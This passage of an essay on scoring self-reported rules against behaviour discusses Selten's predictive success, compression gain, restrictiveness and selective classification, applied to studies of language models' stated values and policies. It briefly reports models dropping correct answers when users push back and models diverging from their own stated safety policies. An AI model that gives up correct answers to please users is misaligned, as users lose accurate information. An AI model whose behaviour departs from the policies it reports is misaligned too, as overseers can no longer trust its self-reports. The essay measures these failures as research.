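| not allowed | not allowed | varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| allowed | not allowed | higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| allowed | allowed | near zero or negative for many models |

Models often chose the neutral options. On the questions about values, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models. On the dilemmas, models from Meta's Llama family mostly picked an action, while some small Mistral models almost always gave neutral answers.

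Correlations between unrelated rankings of 16 items vary around zero by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.26. The 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B is therefore compatible with no relationship, while 0.7 is very unlikely to be due to chance. Slightly negative values, like those for many models in the third condition, may not mean that a model acts against its stated priorities.

Dropping neutral answers can also leave very little to rank. A model that is neutral on 90% of the value questions keeps 120 answers, or an average of 15 comparisons for each value. The researchers excluded models with a neutrality rate above 99%, but a model just under that limit would keep about 12 answers, or 1.5 comparisons per value, which is too few for a sensible ranking. When both rankings are this sparse, we would expect a correlation near zero even from a model with firm priorities. Mahajan and colleagues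 call the correlation an unreliable summary in this condition and conclude that researchers should model neutral answers explicitly instead of discarding them.

### Weak preferences or easy comparisons?

Mahajan and colleagues say the rise from 0.2 to 0.7 comes from removing noise. If a model has no real preference between two values, a forced answer may depend on the wording or the order of the options. Enough of these answers will scramble the model's stated ranking, and letting it decline to answer removes them.

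The design supports this because the revealed ranking stayed the same between the first two conditions, with the same dilemmas and the same forced choices. The test of behaviour did not become easier, so the new stated ranking was a better guide to the order of the values in the dilemmas. In this respect the result is more convincing than GPT-4.1's high score for Adaptive policies, where the difficult prompts disappeared from the test.

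The researchers also found that more capable models had higher correlations in the second condition (0.58 across 16 models, p = 0.02) but not in the other two. This suggests that the ranking is not just noise, which would be unlikely to follow capability. But the evidence is thin because the relationship is not statistically significant with the more common Pearson correlation (0.42, p = 0.11).

On a less favourable reading, the models answered only the easy questions. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* found that models generally give privacy a high priority and creativity a low one, so a question that sets one against the other is easy to answer. Such questions establish the top and bottom of the ranking, which can be enough for a high correlation over 16 values even if the order in the middle is close to guesswork. The ranking would then be little help in predicting how the model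 will handle two values from the middle. The correlation of 0.7 doesn't reveal this, because it doesn't reflect how many questions the model declined.

Both readings may be partly right, since a model's weak preferences probably concern pairs that are hard to decide. But they differ on whether the discarded answers contained any information. A researcher could test this by taking the forced answers, keeping only the pairs on which the model picked a side when it could have chosen a neutral option, and ranking the values again. If the correlation rises to about 0.7, the gain comes from which pairs are counted. If it stays near 0.2, offering the neutral options must have changed the answers.

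Researchers could also compare the model's forced answers on the pairs it later declined with its choices in the dilemmas. If the two match more often than chance, dropping those answers threw away real evidence about the model; otherwise the answers were noise. Mahajan and colleagues report neither comparison, but they have published the models' answers, so other researchers could try both.

They also tested the stated rankings by putting each model's own ranking into its instructions, telling it to follow that order strictly, and giving it the dilemmas again. A few small models came closer to their stated rankings, but many moved further away, including all the Claude models. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the rankings capture robust priorities, because a model may be bad at applying a list of 16 ranked values to a complicated story.

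Survey researchers have argued about the same problem for decades, though they usually measure how stable people's answers are, not whether people act on them. *No-Opinion Filters and Attitude Measurement Reliability* (McClendon and Alwin, 1993) compared questions with and without a filter for people who had no opinion, using two telephone surveys in Akron, Ohio. The filter did not make the remaining answers more reliable, and may have made them less reliable on a self-esteem scale. If it had removed mostly noise, reliability should have risen.

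Mahajan and colleagues cite the survey methodologist Jon Krosnick for their decision to exclude neutral answers, but his later work is evidence against offering them. *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, published by Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues in 2002, analysed nine experiments from three household surveys. Leaving out the no-opinion option did not make answers less consistent over time. People were most likely to choose the option if they had less education or put little effort into answering, and it was chosen more often late in the survey. The researchers concluded that the option may let people avoid the work of reporting opinions they do have.

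More recent evidence is more favourable to the neutral option. In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) asked 4,810 Americans online about eight policies and offered "don't know" to a random half of them. The people who had the option were more confident in the answers they gave, which fits the idea that it removes guesses. One respondent who had to answer a question about the estate tax wrote to the researchers that the answer was "forced and therefore invalid." Offering "don't know" made little difference to overall support for a policy, generally one to three percentage points where it had any effect. The effects were mostly on less prominent issues and among people who knew little about politics.

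At least one study of language models found that forcing a comparison brought out information that an open question had missed. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. In one, models estimated how often they would abandon a correct answer in different academic subjects if a user pushed back. Llama-3.3-70B answered 0% for every subject, which is as uninformative as "it depends" for predicting which subjects it will give way on.

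Blandfort and Pawar counted constant answers like this as a correlation of zero when averaging. This is a milder penalty than Mittal's zero, because random guesses would also average a correlation of zero. Across all the evaluations, the models' direct estimates correlated with their behaviour at only 0.04 on average. When the researchers instead made the models choose which of two situations would produce more of the behaviour, the average rose to 0.22. In an evaluation of misuse under pressure, where nearly all the direct answers were denials, the correlation rose from 0.00 to 0.21. Some of the improvement may come from general knowledge about AI assistants, since models predicted behaviour about as well when asked about assistants in general.

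## How can a rule's permissiveness be measured and subtracted?

Mittal assigned a score of zero to policies too vague to test, and Blandfort and Pawar assigned a correlation of zero to constant answers. In both cases, the researchers chose the size of the penalty by hand. Economists have a method that derives the penalty from the rule itself, by calculating the proportion of possible behaviour the rule permits and subtracting it from the score.

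### Hit rate minus area

The economists Reinhard Selten and W. Krischker introduced the subtraction in 1983 to compare theories of bargaining. In the experiments they studied, players form coalitions and divide what each coalition can earn. A theory typically predicts a set of outcomes instead of a single one, and a larger set makes the theory right more often simply because it includes more of the possible outcomes. Hildebrand, Laing and Rosenthal make the same point about models that predict sets, and conclude that an evaluation should consider a prediction's precision as well as its error rate.

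Selten (1989), in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, which appeared in a journal in 1991, defines the measure as:

m = r − a

Here r is the hit rate, the share of observations that fall inside the predicted set, and a is the area, the size of that set relative to all possible outcomes. For a stated rule, r is the consistency score. After the subtraction, random answers score 0 on average, and a negative score means the behaviour fits the rule worse than random answers would.

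Selten and the economists who followed him used their measures to judge theories about other people's behaviour. This section extends those measures to rules that people or models state about themselves. The colour-naming calculations below illustrate this and are not published results.

In the four-rule example, where one respondent's 100 answers stay fixed and only the stated rule varies, the subtraction gives:

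| Stated rule | Hit rate | Area | Predictive success |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: decides every trial | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| D: "always red" | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| C: decides half the trials | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| A: "it depends" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

"It depends" drops from first place to last. With two possible answers, the measure can also be written as m = c × (h − 0.5), where c is coverage and h is accuracy on the decided trials. Rules B and C are equally accurate, but C decides half as many trials, so it gets half the score. Withdrawing half of Rule B's verdicts at random therefore lowers predictive success from 0.30 to 0.15, even though it raises the consistency score.

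Rule D still earns 0.20, because area takes no account of which answer the respondent favours.

Subtracting area from hit rate in Mittal's audit of safety policies gives different results from Mittal's own penalty. A testable policy permits one of two responses to each scored prompt, refusing or complying, so its area is 0.5. If each of o4-mini's 13 missing policies counts as vacuous, the model has a hit rate of 0.858 and an area of 0.644, so its score is 0.21. GPT-4.1 scores 0.05, so o4-mini keeps a clear lead, which Mittal's penalty had almost eliminated. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B score −0.21 and −0.26, so they matched their own policies less often than coin flips would have. These figures still ignore the prompts for which Mittal found no clear prediction. If the policy were treated as permitting either response on those prompts, GPT-4.1's score would be even closer to 0.

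### Why subtract instead of dividing?

*Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) lists the requirements that Selten set for any sensible measure based on r and a. The score should rise with the hit rate if the area stays the same, and fall as the area grows if the hit rate stays the same. The two trivial theories should also get equal scores, because neither gives a reason to expect one outcome over another. One permits every outcome and is always right, and the other permits none and is always wrong. In the colour task, they would be "I might say anything" and a contradiction such as "I never say red, and I never say anything else."

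Many formulas meet these requirements, so Selten needed stronger requirements to single out r − a. In one version, he added that the score should change smoothly and that a comparison between two theories should depend only on the difference in their hit rates and the difference in their areas. Any measure that satisfies these requirements ranks theories in the same order as r − a. In another version, he required that the score for two pooled samples be the weighted average of their separate scores. This also determines the scores themselves, apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

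The pooling requirement suits stated rules because it lets a researcher score each case separately and take the average. The requirement about differences is more debatable, because it implies that ten extra percentage points of area always add the same penalty. With ten colour names to choose from, a rule that goes from permitting one name to permitting two becomes much less precise, whereas going from eight to nine changes little. Under r − a, the penalty rises by 0.10 in both cases.

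Selten also considered two rival formulas, r/a and (r − a)/(1 − a). Other researchers had already used the second. He tested the formulas by asking which set of outcomes a person who knew all the probabilities would predict in order to get the highest expected score. Suppose a respondent says "red" 40% of the time, "white" 25% and "pink" 12%, uses each of six other names at most 8% of the time, and never says "green".

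| Names the rule permits | Hit rate | Area | r − a | r/a | (r − a)/(1 − a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 4.0 | 0.33 |
| red, white, pink | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 2.6 | 0.67 |
| all except green | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 1.00 |

Under r/a, the highest-scoring rule always predicts only the most likely outcome, however often that outcome fails to occur. Under (r − a)/(1 − a), the highest-scoring rule allows everything except the least likely outcome, so the nearly empty rule "anything but green" gets a perfect score. Under r − a, the highest-scoring rule allows every outcome that is more likely than average, which in this example means the three names used more than 10% of the time. Selten rejected the first two measures because they favour extremely narrow or extremely broad rules.

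The choice of formula can also reverse the conclusion of a real study. In *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, Akgün and Gerasimou (2026) compared explanations of how members of a knitting website picked dresses and ponchos from small menus, concentrating on people whose choices no single order of preference could explain. A shortlisting model, in which people eliminate some options by one criterion and choose among the rest by another, fully explained fewer than 10% of these people in each experiment. The more successful of the two limited-attention models, in which people choose their favourite among the options they notice, explained 92% of them in one experiment and all of them in the other.

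Under a limited-attention model, a choice that seems to contradict someone's preferences may mean only that they overlooked something. Akgün and Gerasimou found that these models also explained far more randomly generated choices. In both experiments, a limited-attention model ranked first by r − a, and shortlisting ranked first by r/a. A researcher who reports one formula should also report r and a, so that readers can see which of them produced the ranking.

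### Random choosers as a yardstick

Akgün and Gerasimou measured area by simulating 10,000 random choosers for each experiment and counting how many each model could explain. The method comes from research on *revealed preference*, in which researchers infer people's preferences from what they buy.

If someone buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, they reveal that they like the first at least as much. A standard test, the generalized axiom of revealed preference, checks whether these comparisons contradict one another. If they don't, the purchases fit some stable set of preferences. But the test can be too easy to pass. If everything a person could afford on one day was also affordable on another with money left over, no pair of purchases on those two days can produce a contradiction.

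In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed checking how hard the test is to pass by simulating shoppers who choose at random within each budget. The test's power is the share of these shoppers who fail, and its area is the share who pass. In 2011 Timothy Beatty and Ian Crawford recommended using this area in Selten's formula, with the share of real people who pass as the hit rate.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied the approach to GPT-3.5 in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*. They asked the model to divide 100 points between two goods at 25 different sets of prices, with 100 runs in each of four domains: investments, payments now or later, payments to itself or someone else, and food. Between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs in each domain contained no contradictions. Of simulated random choosers, 99.9% failed this test, so the area was about 0.001 and subtracting it makes almost no difference.

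GPT-3.5 averaged at least 0.997 in every domain on an index that also gives credit for near-consistency. People who did the same version of the tasks, one of three groups in a sample of 347 Americans, averaged between 0.963 and 0.985. GPT-3.5's high scores depended on how prices were presented. Its averages fell to between 0.70 and 0.90 when Chen and colleagues gave prices as points per unit instead of units per point. They tested whether GPT-3.5's choices fitted a rule from economic theory, and never asked it to state a rule.

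A test that nearly all random choosers fail may still be easy to pass without thinking. Someone who ignores the prices and always puts 50 points on each good will never violate the axiom, because spending fixed shares of a budget fits a common type of utility function. Chen and colleagues' estimates suggest that GPT-3.5 moved points towards the cheaper good, but a comparison with random choosers alone could not have ruled out the fixed split.

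### A stricter penalty from data compression

Cueva replaces Selten's straight subtraction with a penalty based on data compression. The idea is to treat a theory as a code for recording what happened. A good theory makes the record shorter, because it lets the code reserve its shortest entries for the outcomes that actually occur. With I possible outcomes, of which the theory permits A, the derivation runs as follows:

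1. Without a theory, every outcome gets an entry of the same length, log I. This is the benchmark.
2. The theory gives each permitted outcome a likelihood of 1, as if some version of the theory predicted it with certainty. Every other outcome gets 1/I.
3. These likelihoods add up to S = A + (I − A)/I. The total is more than 1 if the theory permits anything, so dividing each likelihood by S turns them into probabilities. The division adds log S to the length of every entry, and the more outcomes the theory permits, the larger this addition is.
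4. A miss adds a further log I. The average entry therefore has length (1 − r) × log I + log S.

*Compression gain* is the proportion by which the theory shortens the record relative to the benchmark:

g = r − (log S ÷ log I)

Selten's formula subtracts A/I, and Cueva's, called compression gain, subtracts the ratio of two logarithms. Both give 0 to a theory that permits everything and to one that permits nothing. Compression gain is lower than Selten's score for every theory in between.

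With two possible answers and a rule that permits one of them, S is 1.5 and the penalty is log 1.5 ÷ log 2, or about 0.585, so the rule must match more than about 58.5% of the answers to score above zero. A rule that matches 55% scores 0.05 under Selten's formula and about −0.035 under Cueva's.

This happens because step 3 gives the permitted answer a probability of two-thirds, which is too high for a rule that is right 55% of the time. A code that gave the permitted answer 55% and the other 45% would shorten the record, though by less than 1%. So a negative compression gain may only mean that the rule is less reliable than the code assumes, not that it is useless to an observer.

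Compression gain, applied trial by trial to the four-rule example, is about 0.215 for Rule B, 0.115 for "always red", 0.108 for Rule C and 0 for "it depends". Selten's measure gives the same order, but here "always red" and Rule C are almost level.

Cueva's reanalysis of an experiment on cooperation shows that the stricter penalty can matter in practice. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each earns more by defecting whatever the other does. In this version one player moved first, and each of 96 people wrote down what they would do as first mover and how they would respond to cooperation and to defection, which makes eight possible plans. The best of five theories assumes that people give some weight to what would happen if everyone acted as they do. It permits three of the eight plans, and 55.2% of the people chose one of them. Its predictive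 success is positive, at 0.552 − 0.375 = 0.177, but its compression gain is −0.067, and the other four theories also had negative gains.

When Cueva let the theories assign probabilities to plans, the best theory's gain rose to 0.107. Much of the improvement came from giving some misses a higher likelihood than others. A third of the people planned to defect in every situation, which the theory excludes. The all-or-nothing version gives this plan a likelihood of 0.125, the same as any other miss, while the probabilistic version gives it 0.41. Counting violations of a stated rule discards the same kind of information, because calling an apple red when it is just below one's threshold counts as much as calling it red when it is almost entirely white.

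### Rules that leave a number open

Suppose a participant in the colour task says, "I call it red if enough of it is red." The rule gives no threshold, so either answer could be right at each of the 13 levels of colour. If we count case by case, the area is 1 and the rule looks vacuous. But the rule does forbid switching from "red" back to "white" as the amount of red increases. Only 14 of the 8,192 possible patterns of "red" and "white" over the 13 levels fit, so the area is less than 0.002 when we count patterns, and the rule looks extremely strict.

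Both figures are misleading. A respondent who slips once will usually fall outside the 14 patterns while staying very close to one of them. And a scorer who chooses the threshold after seeing the answers can find a fair match for almost anything. If the respondent flips a coin at each level, the best-fitting threshold will match about 69% of the answers on average, compared with 50% for a threshold set in advance. Nemitz and colleagues fitted thresholds to their participants' own answers, and these thresholds agreed with the answers more than 80% of the time. That result needs a similar benchmark, although the benchmark would be lower than 69% for participants who gave more answers.

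Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measure the *restrictiveness* of theories with adjustable numbers, where exact counting fails in the same way. They generate many random data sets, within limits the researcher considers plausible, and fit the theory to each one. Restrictiveness is the theory's remaining error divided by the error of a naive rule, averaged over the data sets. It is 0 for a theory that can fit anything and 1 for a theory that never does better than the naive rule. For "enough of it is red", the best threshold leaves about 4.1 errors in 13 coin flips and a fixed threshold leaves 6.5, so the restrictiveness is roughly 0.63. This describes the rule more reasonably than either area does.

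A second measure, *completeness*, shows how well the theory does on real data. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, explains it as the share of the avoidable error that a theory removes:

completeness = (naive rule's error − theory's error) ÷ (naive rule's error − lowest achievable error)

The lowest achievable error is usually above zero, because people respond differently to the same case. With enough responses, researchers can estimate this minimum using a lookup table that predicts the average response to each case.

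Fudenberg and colleagues applied both measures to cumulative prospect theory, which describes how people value gambles. Their version has three adjustable numbers, one for how people value money and two for how they distort probabilities. The theory was 95% complete on people's valuations of 25 gambles. But it also removed 71% of the avoidable error on random valuations constrained only by basic principles, such as preferring a better chance of the larger prize. Its restrictiveness was therefore only 0.29.

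Fudenberg and colleagues report the two measures separately, but suggest that researchers could combine them as completeness + restrictiveness − 1. This score equals the theory's completeness on real data minus its completeness on random data, which is Selten's subtraction in another form. The last column shows the score for four versions of the theory.

| Adjustable numbers | Completeness | Restrictiveness | Combined |
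|---|---|---|---|
| money, both for probability | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| both for probability | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| money, one for probability | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| money only | 0.18 | 0.81 | −0.01 |

The version with two numbers for probability does best. Adding the third number raises completeness by 4 points but lowers restrictiveness by 20. The same comparison could show whether an extra qualification in a stated rule improves the fit enough to justify the behaviour it newly permits.

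The choice of hypothetical data still matters. Ellis and Neff (2026), in *Model Complexity and Restrictiveness*, show that when the data are coin flips, a version of restrictiveness closely matches Rademacher complexity, a measure from learning theory of how well a set of rules can fit pure noise. The 69% match for an unspecified threshold is also a measure of fit to coin flips. With 130 levels of colour instead of 13, it would fall to about 57%, and with more levels it would approach 50%. The match also approaches 50% for any other yes-or-no theory that rules out at least one pattern in every large enough set of cases, so with enough cases a coin-flip benchmark rates all such theories as equally strict, even if they differ in how much they permit. Ellis and Neff conclude that restrictiveness is most useful when the researcher chooses hypothetical data that are meaningful for the problem.

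### Scoring a theory before it is fitted

Fudenberg and colleagues measure a theory's completeness using the parameter values that best fit the data. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) instead scores a theory as its supporters would hold it before seeing the data. It draws parameter values from a range based on earlier research and averages the errors of the resulting predictions.

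Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, keeps 85% of the completeness it has when fitted, and prospect theory keeps 66%. A theory in which people give extra weight to disappointing outcomes keeps only 3%, so its good fit came almost entirely from adjusting it to the data.

Einsiedler also splits restrictiveness into two parts. The first, f, reflects the patterns that the theory's formula can't produce with any parameter values. The second, p, reflects how narrowly the expected parameter values confine the theory's predictions. Total restrictiveness is 1 − (1 − f) × (1 − p), so a theory with a flexible formula can still be restrictive if its supporters expect the parameters to lie in a narrow range.

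For "enough of it is red", an experimenter could ask in advance which thresholds the participant considers plausible. Someone who answers "between 55% and 65%" has made a more specific claim than someone who answers "between 10% and 90%", and neither has to give an exact figure. How a wide range should affect the score depends on what the range represents. If the participant has one threshold but doesn't know what it is, Einsiedler's basic measure averages the errors over the whole range, so a wide range lowers completeness. If the threshold really varies from object to object, a narrow range is wrong. Einsiedler has a separate measure for populations whose members differ, which gives the best score when the predicted spread matches the actual spread.

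The framework also includes *scope*, the set of domains in which a theory makes predictions. Each domain has a weight, and a theory gets nothing for domains outside its scope. Suppose familiar objects and plain shapes each have a weight of 0.5. A rule about familiar objects alone, with a completeness of 0.6, gets 0.3 overall. If the respondent extends the rule to shapes and its completeness there is 0.2, the total rises to 0.4. If the extended rule predicts shapes worse than the naive rule does, with a completeness of −0.2, the total falls to 0.2. Restrictiveness, however, increases whenever the extended rule excludes anything, even the wrong things, so researchers need to look at the totals for both completeness and restrictiveness.

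Scope applies to whole domains, so a respondent can't withdraw a rule from individual cases that turn out badly. But the experimenter decides how to divide the domains, and narrower domains make selective withdrawal easier.

### Estimating area from free text

When a respondent states a rule in their own words, coders can list every response it allows in each case. They see the rule and the case but not the respondent's answers. The average share of possible responses they list is the area. The experimenter then scores the real answers against the same lists, so an escape clause that adds to the hit rate also adds to the area. Having two coders work independently shows how much the area depends on interpretation.

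Another way is to simulate random responders, as in the revealed-preference studies. The experimenter mixes random responses with the real ones, and a judge who doesn't know which is which decides whether each one violates the rule. The share of random responses that pass estimates the area. When the area is near 0.5, the standard error is about 5 percentage points with 100 random responses and half a point with 10,000.

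Random responders have an advantage when the judge is lenient. Suppose the judge excuses a share e of all violations, whether the responses are real or random. The hit rate and the area both rise, and their difference becomes:

(1 − e) × (r − a)

If a judge excuses one in ten violations of Rule B, the hit rate rises from 0.80 to 0.82 and the area from 0.50 to 0.55, so predictive success falls from 0.30 to 0.27. If the area came from a literal reading of the rule instead, the same leniency would raise predictive success to 0.32. Using the same judge for both the hit rate and the area no longer protects against this inflation if the judge can tell real responses from random ones, for example because only the real ones come with an explanation.

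### Which responses count as possible?

Every measure of permissiveness needs a list of possible responses. Suppose the respondent in the four-rule example says, "Red or white, depending on the apple." The table shows what happens to predictive success when the experimenter adds buttons for other colours that the respondent never presses.

| Stated rule | 2 buttons | 3 buttons | 10 buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
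| "Red or white, depending on the apple" | 0 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| B: one answer on every trial | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| D: "always red" | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

With ten buttons, the vague rule scores higher than the precise one because it gets credit for excluding eight colours that nobody would have chosen. Compression gain has the same problem, giving the vague rule 0.55 and Rule B 0.52. The score depends just as much on how the coder reads the rule. "It depends on the apple" scores 0 if the coder takes it to permit all ten colours, but 0.80 if the coder assumes the respondent meant red or white. When responses are open-ended, the experimenter has to invent the categories. A policy of refusing a request excludes half the possible responses if the categories are "refuse" and "comply", but two-thirds if "partly comply" is added.

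Fudenberg and colleagues tested how much their result for prospect theory depended on this kind of choice. When they allowed hypothetical valuations that broke the basic principles about better and worse gambles, restrictiveness rose only from 0.29 to 0.35. When they slightly changed the probabilities of the hypothetical valuations, restrictiveness ranged from 0.17 to 0.41. They conclude that the theory is flexible in any case, which seems right. But that range is wide compared with the gap between some of the versions they rank, at 0.43 and 0.49, so the ranking may be unreliable unless the versions' scores tend to rise and fall together.

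For stated rules, a more sensible default is to draw the random responses from real respondents' answers. Chen and colleagues used a check of this type when they resampled their human participants' choices. If the pool is 70% "red" and 30% "white", the rule "red or white" scores 0 however many unused buttons there are. "Always red" also scores 0, because 70% of the pool would satisfy it. Rule B keeps a score of 0.22, assuming it predicts "red" on 70 of the 100 trials.

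The score then depends on whose answers go into the pool. If they are the respondent's own, the area measures how well the rule would do if the respondent gave the same mix of answers in a random order. If they come from other people and the experimenter matches them drawing by drawing, a respondent who accurately states a rule that everyone follows will get almost no credit, because everyone else's answers satisfy it too. That is reasonable for measuring what is distinctive about the respondent, but too harsh for testing whether the respondent's description is true.

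## How should cases on which a rule is silent be counted?

If a rule permits every response in some case, that case counts fully towards both the hit rate and the area, so it cancels out when Selten's measure subtracts the area from the hit rate. Researchers who don't measure area have to decide how to count a silent case. They can drop it, count it as consistent, count it as a violation, or give it the credit a guess would earn.

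In the four-rule example, Rule B decides all 100 trials and matches the respondent's answer on 80. Rule C decides 50 and matches on 40. Rule A, "it depends", decides none.

| Treatment of a silent trial | Rule B | Rule C | Rule A | Withdrawing a verdict raises the score if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop it | 80% | 80% | no score | it is less likely to be right than the rule's average verdict |
| Count it as consistent | 80% | 90% | 100% | there is any chance that it is wrong |
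| Count it as a violation | 80% | 40% | 0% | never |
| Give chance credit (0.5) | 80% | 65% | 50% | it is less likely to be right than a coin flip |

Dropping silent trials is a sensible way to measure how often the respondent's definite claims are true. But it gives B and C the same score, 80%, although C gives an observer no guidance on half the trials. It also rewards a respondent for withdrawing useful verdicts. Someone whose verdicts are right 80% of the time gains by withdrawing one that is 75% likely to be right, and each such withdrawal raises the average, so even more accurate verdicts become worth withdrawing. In the colour study, a model that gave verdicts only on wholly white or wholly coloured drawings would have scored close to 100%.

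Counting silence as a violation, as Mittal's opacity penalty does, removes this incentive but makes guessing score higher than silence. If the respondent filled C's 50 gaps with coin flips, its expected score would rise from 40% to 65%, though an observer would learn nothing more.

Chance credit gives C that 65% without the coin flips. With two possible answers, the score is always 0.5 plus Selten's predictive success, so both rank rules in the same order. With more answers, a scorer can give 1/n credit whenever the response is one of the n that the rule permits, which is the success rate of an observer who picks at random from those n. "Red or white, depending on the apple" then scores 50% however many unused colour buttons the experimenter adds, and stays below Rule B's 80%. Under Selten's measure, the vague rule moves ahead when those buttons are added. With chance credit, a rule that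 permits all ten colours scores only 10%.

### Why one number is not enough

A scorer can calculate all four results from two numbers, the coverage c and the accuracy on decided cases h:

- silent cases dropped: h
- counted as consistent: 1 − c × (1 − h)
- counted as violations: c × h
- given chance credit: 0.5 + c × (h − 0.5)

Readers cannot recover c and h from a single score. A product c × h of 40% could come from Rule C, or from a rule that decides every trial and is right on 40% of them, which is worse than guessing.

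Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, reported both numbers. An anchor is a short rule that an algorithm finds to explain one prediction by a classifier, so it is not a self-report. For example, one classifier almost always rates a sentence as positive if it contains "not" and "bad". For a classifier f, an input x and a rule A, the two measures are:

precision = P(f(z) = f(x), given that A applies to z)

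coverage = P(A applies to z)

Here z is a random variation on x. The algorithm searches for the rule with the greatest coverage among those with a precision of at least 95%. Maximizing precision alone would be useless, because a rule that repeats every detail of x is perfectly precise but applies to almost nothing else. Some anchors are nearly that specific. For example, a classifier predicted with a probability of only 57% that a certain man earned more than $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction had nine conditions, including his age range, race and occupation.

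Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME, their earlier method, which explains a prediction by giving each feature a weight. They asked 26 students to predict a classifier's output on ten new cases before seeing any explanation, and on ten more after each round of explanations. The students had to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. The table gives the results for the income data. Its last three columns are calculated from the averages in the first two.

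| Explanations seen | Precision | Coverage | Right, of all cases | Wrong, of all cases | With chance credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 54.8% | 79.6% | 44% | 36% | 54% |
| one from LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 61% | 28% | 66% |
| one anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 43% | 0% | 72% |
| two from LIME | 89.9% | 78.5% | 71% | 8% | 81% |
| two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 54% | 8% | 73% |

The "right" column, which is precision multiplied by coverage, is almost the same for students who had seen nothing (44%) and students who had seen one anchor (43%). But the first group was wrong on about a third of all cases, while the second was never wrong. The choice of summary also affects which single explanation looks better, since LIME scores higher on the product and the anchor scores higher with chance credit. After two explanations, LIME was ahead on both precision and coverage. This income result may not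 generalise, because only about 13 students saw each kind of explanation and LIME had much lower precision in the other tabular data set, about people released from prison (72.9% against 95.8%).

Another option is to hold either precision or coverage fixed and compare the other. Ribeiro and colleagues let simulated LIME users predict only above a confidence cutoff, and adjusted the cutoff until their precision matched that of simulated anchor users. Neither method then had consistently higher coverage. For one type of classifier, anchors covered 10.7% of the income data and LIME covered 21.6%, but on a set of loan data anchors covered 28.6% and LIME covered 12.2%. The researchers note that real users couldn't have set the cutoff this way, because doing so requires the test answers.

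Selective classification, the study of classifiers that may abstain, usually reports results as a curve, made by varying the cutoff over its whole range. Coverage is the share of cases the classifier answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) explains that rejecting more cases can lower the risk but also lowers coverage, so researchers plot one against the other. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) notes that the risk alone is useful to a patient who wants to know how likely an accepted prediction is to be wrong. A hospital choosing between two systems also needs to know how many patients each would leave without a prediction.

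Researchers often reduce the curve to the area beneath it, which has the same problem as other single numbers. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) shows that this area is the average risk over evenly spaced levels of coverage. A classifier that is excellent at 50% coverage and poor at 90% can have the same area as one that is mediocre throughout. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which evaluates systems for scientific reasoning, therefore also reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage.

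A stated rule gives only one point on such a curve. An experimenter can get more by asking how sure the respondent is of each verdict. Suppose Rule B is right on 45 of the 50 trials where the respondent is surest and on 35 of the other 50. At 50% coverage, Rule B is then 90% accurate and Rule C is 80% accurate, so they are no longer tied.

### A product that subtracts the base rate first

Rule-learning programs search data for rules of the form "if these conditions hold, the class is X", and they need a single score to rank the candidates. Lavrač, Flach and Zupan (1999), in *Rule Evaluation Measures*, proposed weighted relative accuracy:

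weighted relative accuracy = p(conditions) × [p(class, given the conditions) − p(class)]

The first factor is coverage, and the second is how much more common the class is among the covered cases than in the data as a whole.

A scorer can treat a stated rule's "red" and "white" verdicts as two separate rules and add their scores. Suppose Rule B predicts "red" on 70 trials and is right on 60 of them, and predicts "white" on 30 and is right on 20. The red part scores 0.7 × (60/70 − 0.7) = 0.11 and the white part scores 0.3 × (20/30 − 0.3) = 0.11, totalling 0.22. If C's 50 verdicts are a representative half of B's, C scores 0.11. "It depends" scores 0 because it covers no trials, and "always red" scores 0 because it covers every trial and so can't improve on the base rate. Selten's measure gives the same figures when the experimenter draws the random responses from the respondent's own answers.

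This is better than multiplying coverage by accuracy because verdicts that only match the base rate add nothing to the score. In a later test on 23 data sets, it made the rule sets learned by the CN2 program about nine times smaller on average, with only a small loss of accuracy.

Weighted relative accuracy is still a single number, so a rule that covers half as many cases with twice the improvement over the base rate gets the same score. It also fixes how many correct verdicts are needed to offset a wrong one. *An Analysis of Rule Evaluation Metrics* (Fürnkranz and Flach, 2003) found that all the commonly used measures for one family of rule learners are equivalent either to precision or to a weighted difference between the correct and incorrect cases a rule covers. Weighted relative accuracy is of the second kind and takes its weights from the base rate. When 70% of answers are "red", a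 correct "red" verdict adds 0.3 points and a wrong one subtracts 0.7, so one mistake cancels more than two successes. For "white", the weights are reversed. These weights are reasonable for judging a rule against the base rate, but they don't reflect how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### Observers who may say they cannot guess

When an explanation is in free text, a reader has to judge whether it decides a case. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (*Do Models Explain Themselves?*, 2023) included this judgement in a test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now several generations old. They wanted to measure *counterfactual simulatability*, which is whether someone who has read a model's explanation of one answer can predict the model's answers to other questions.

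In one example, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said that it isn't. The test collects such cases systematically:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
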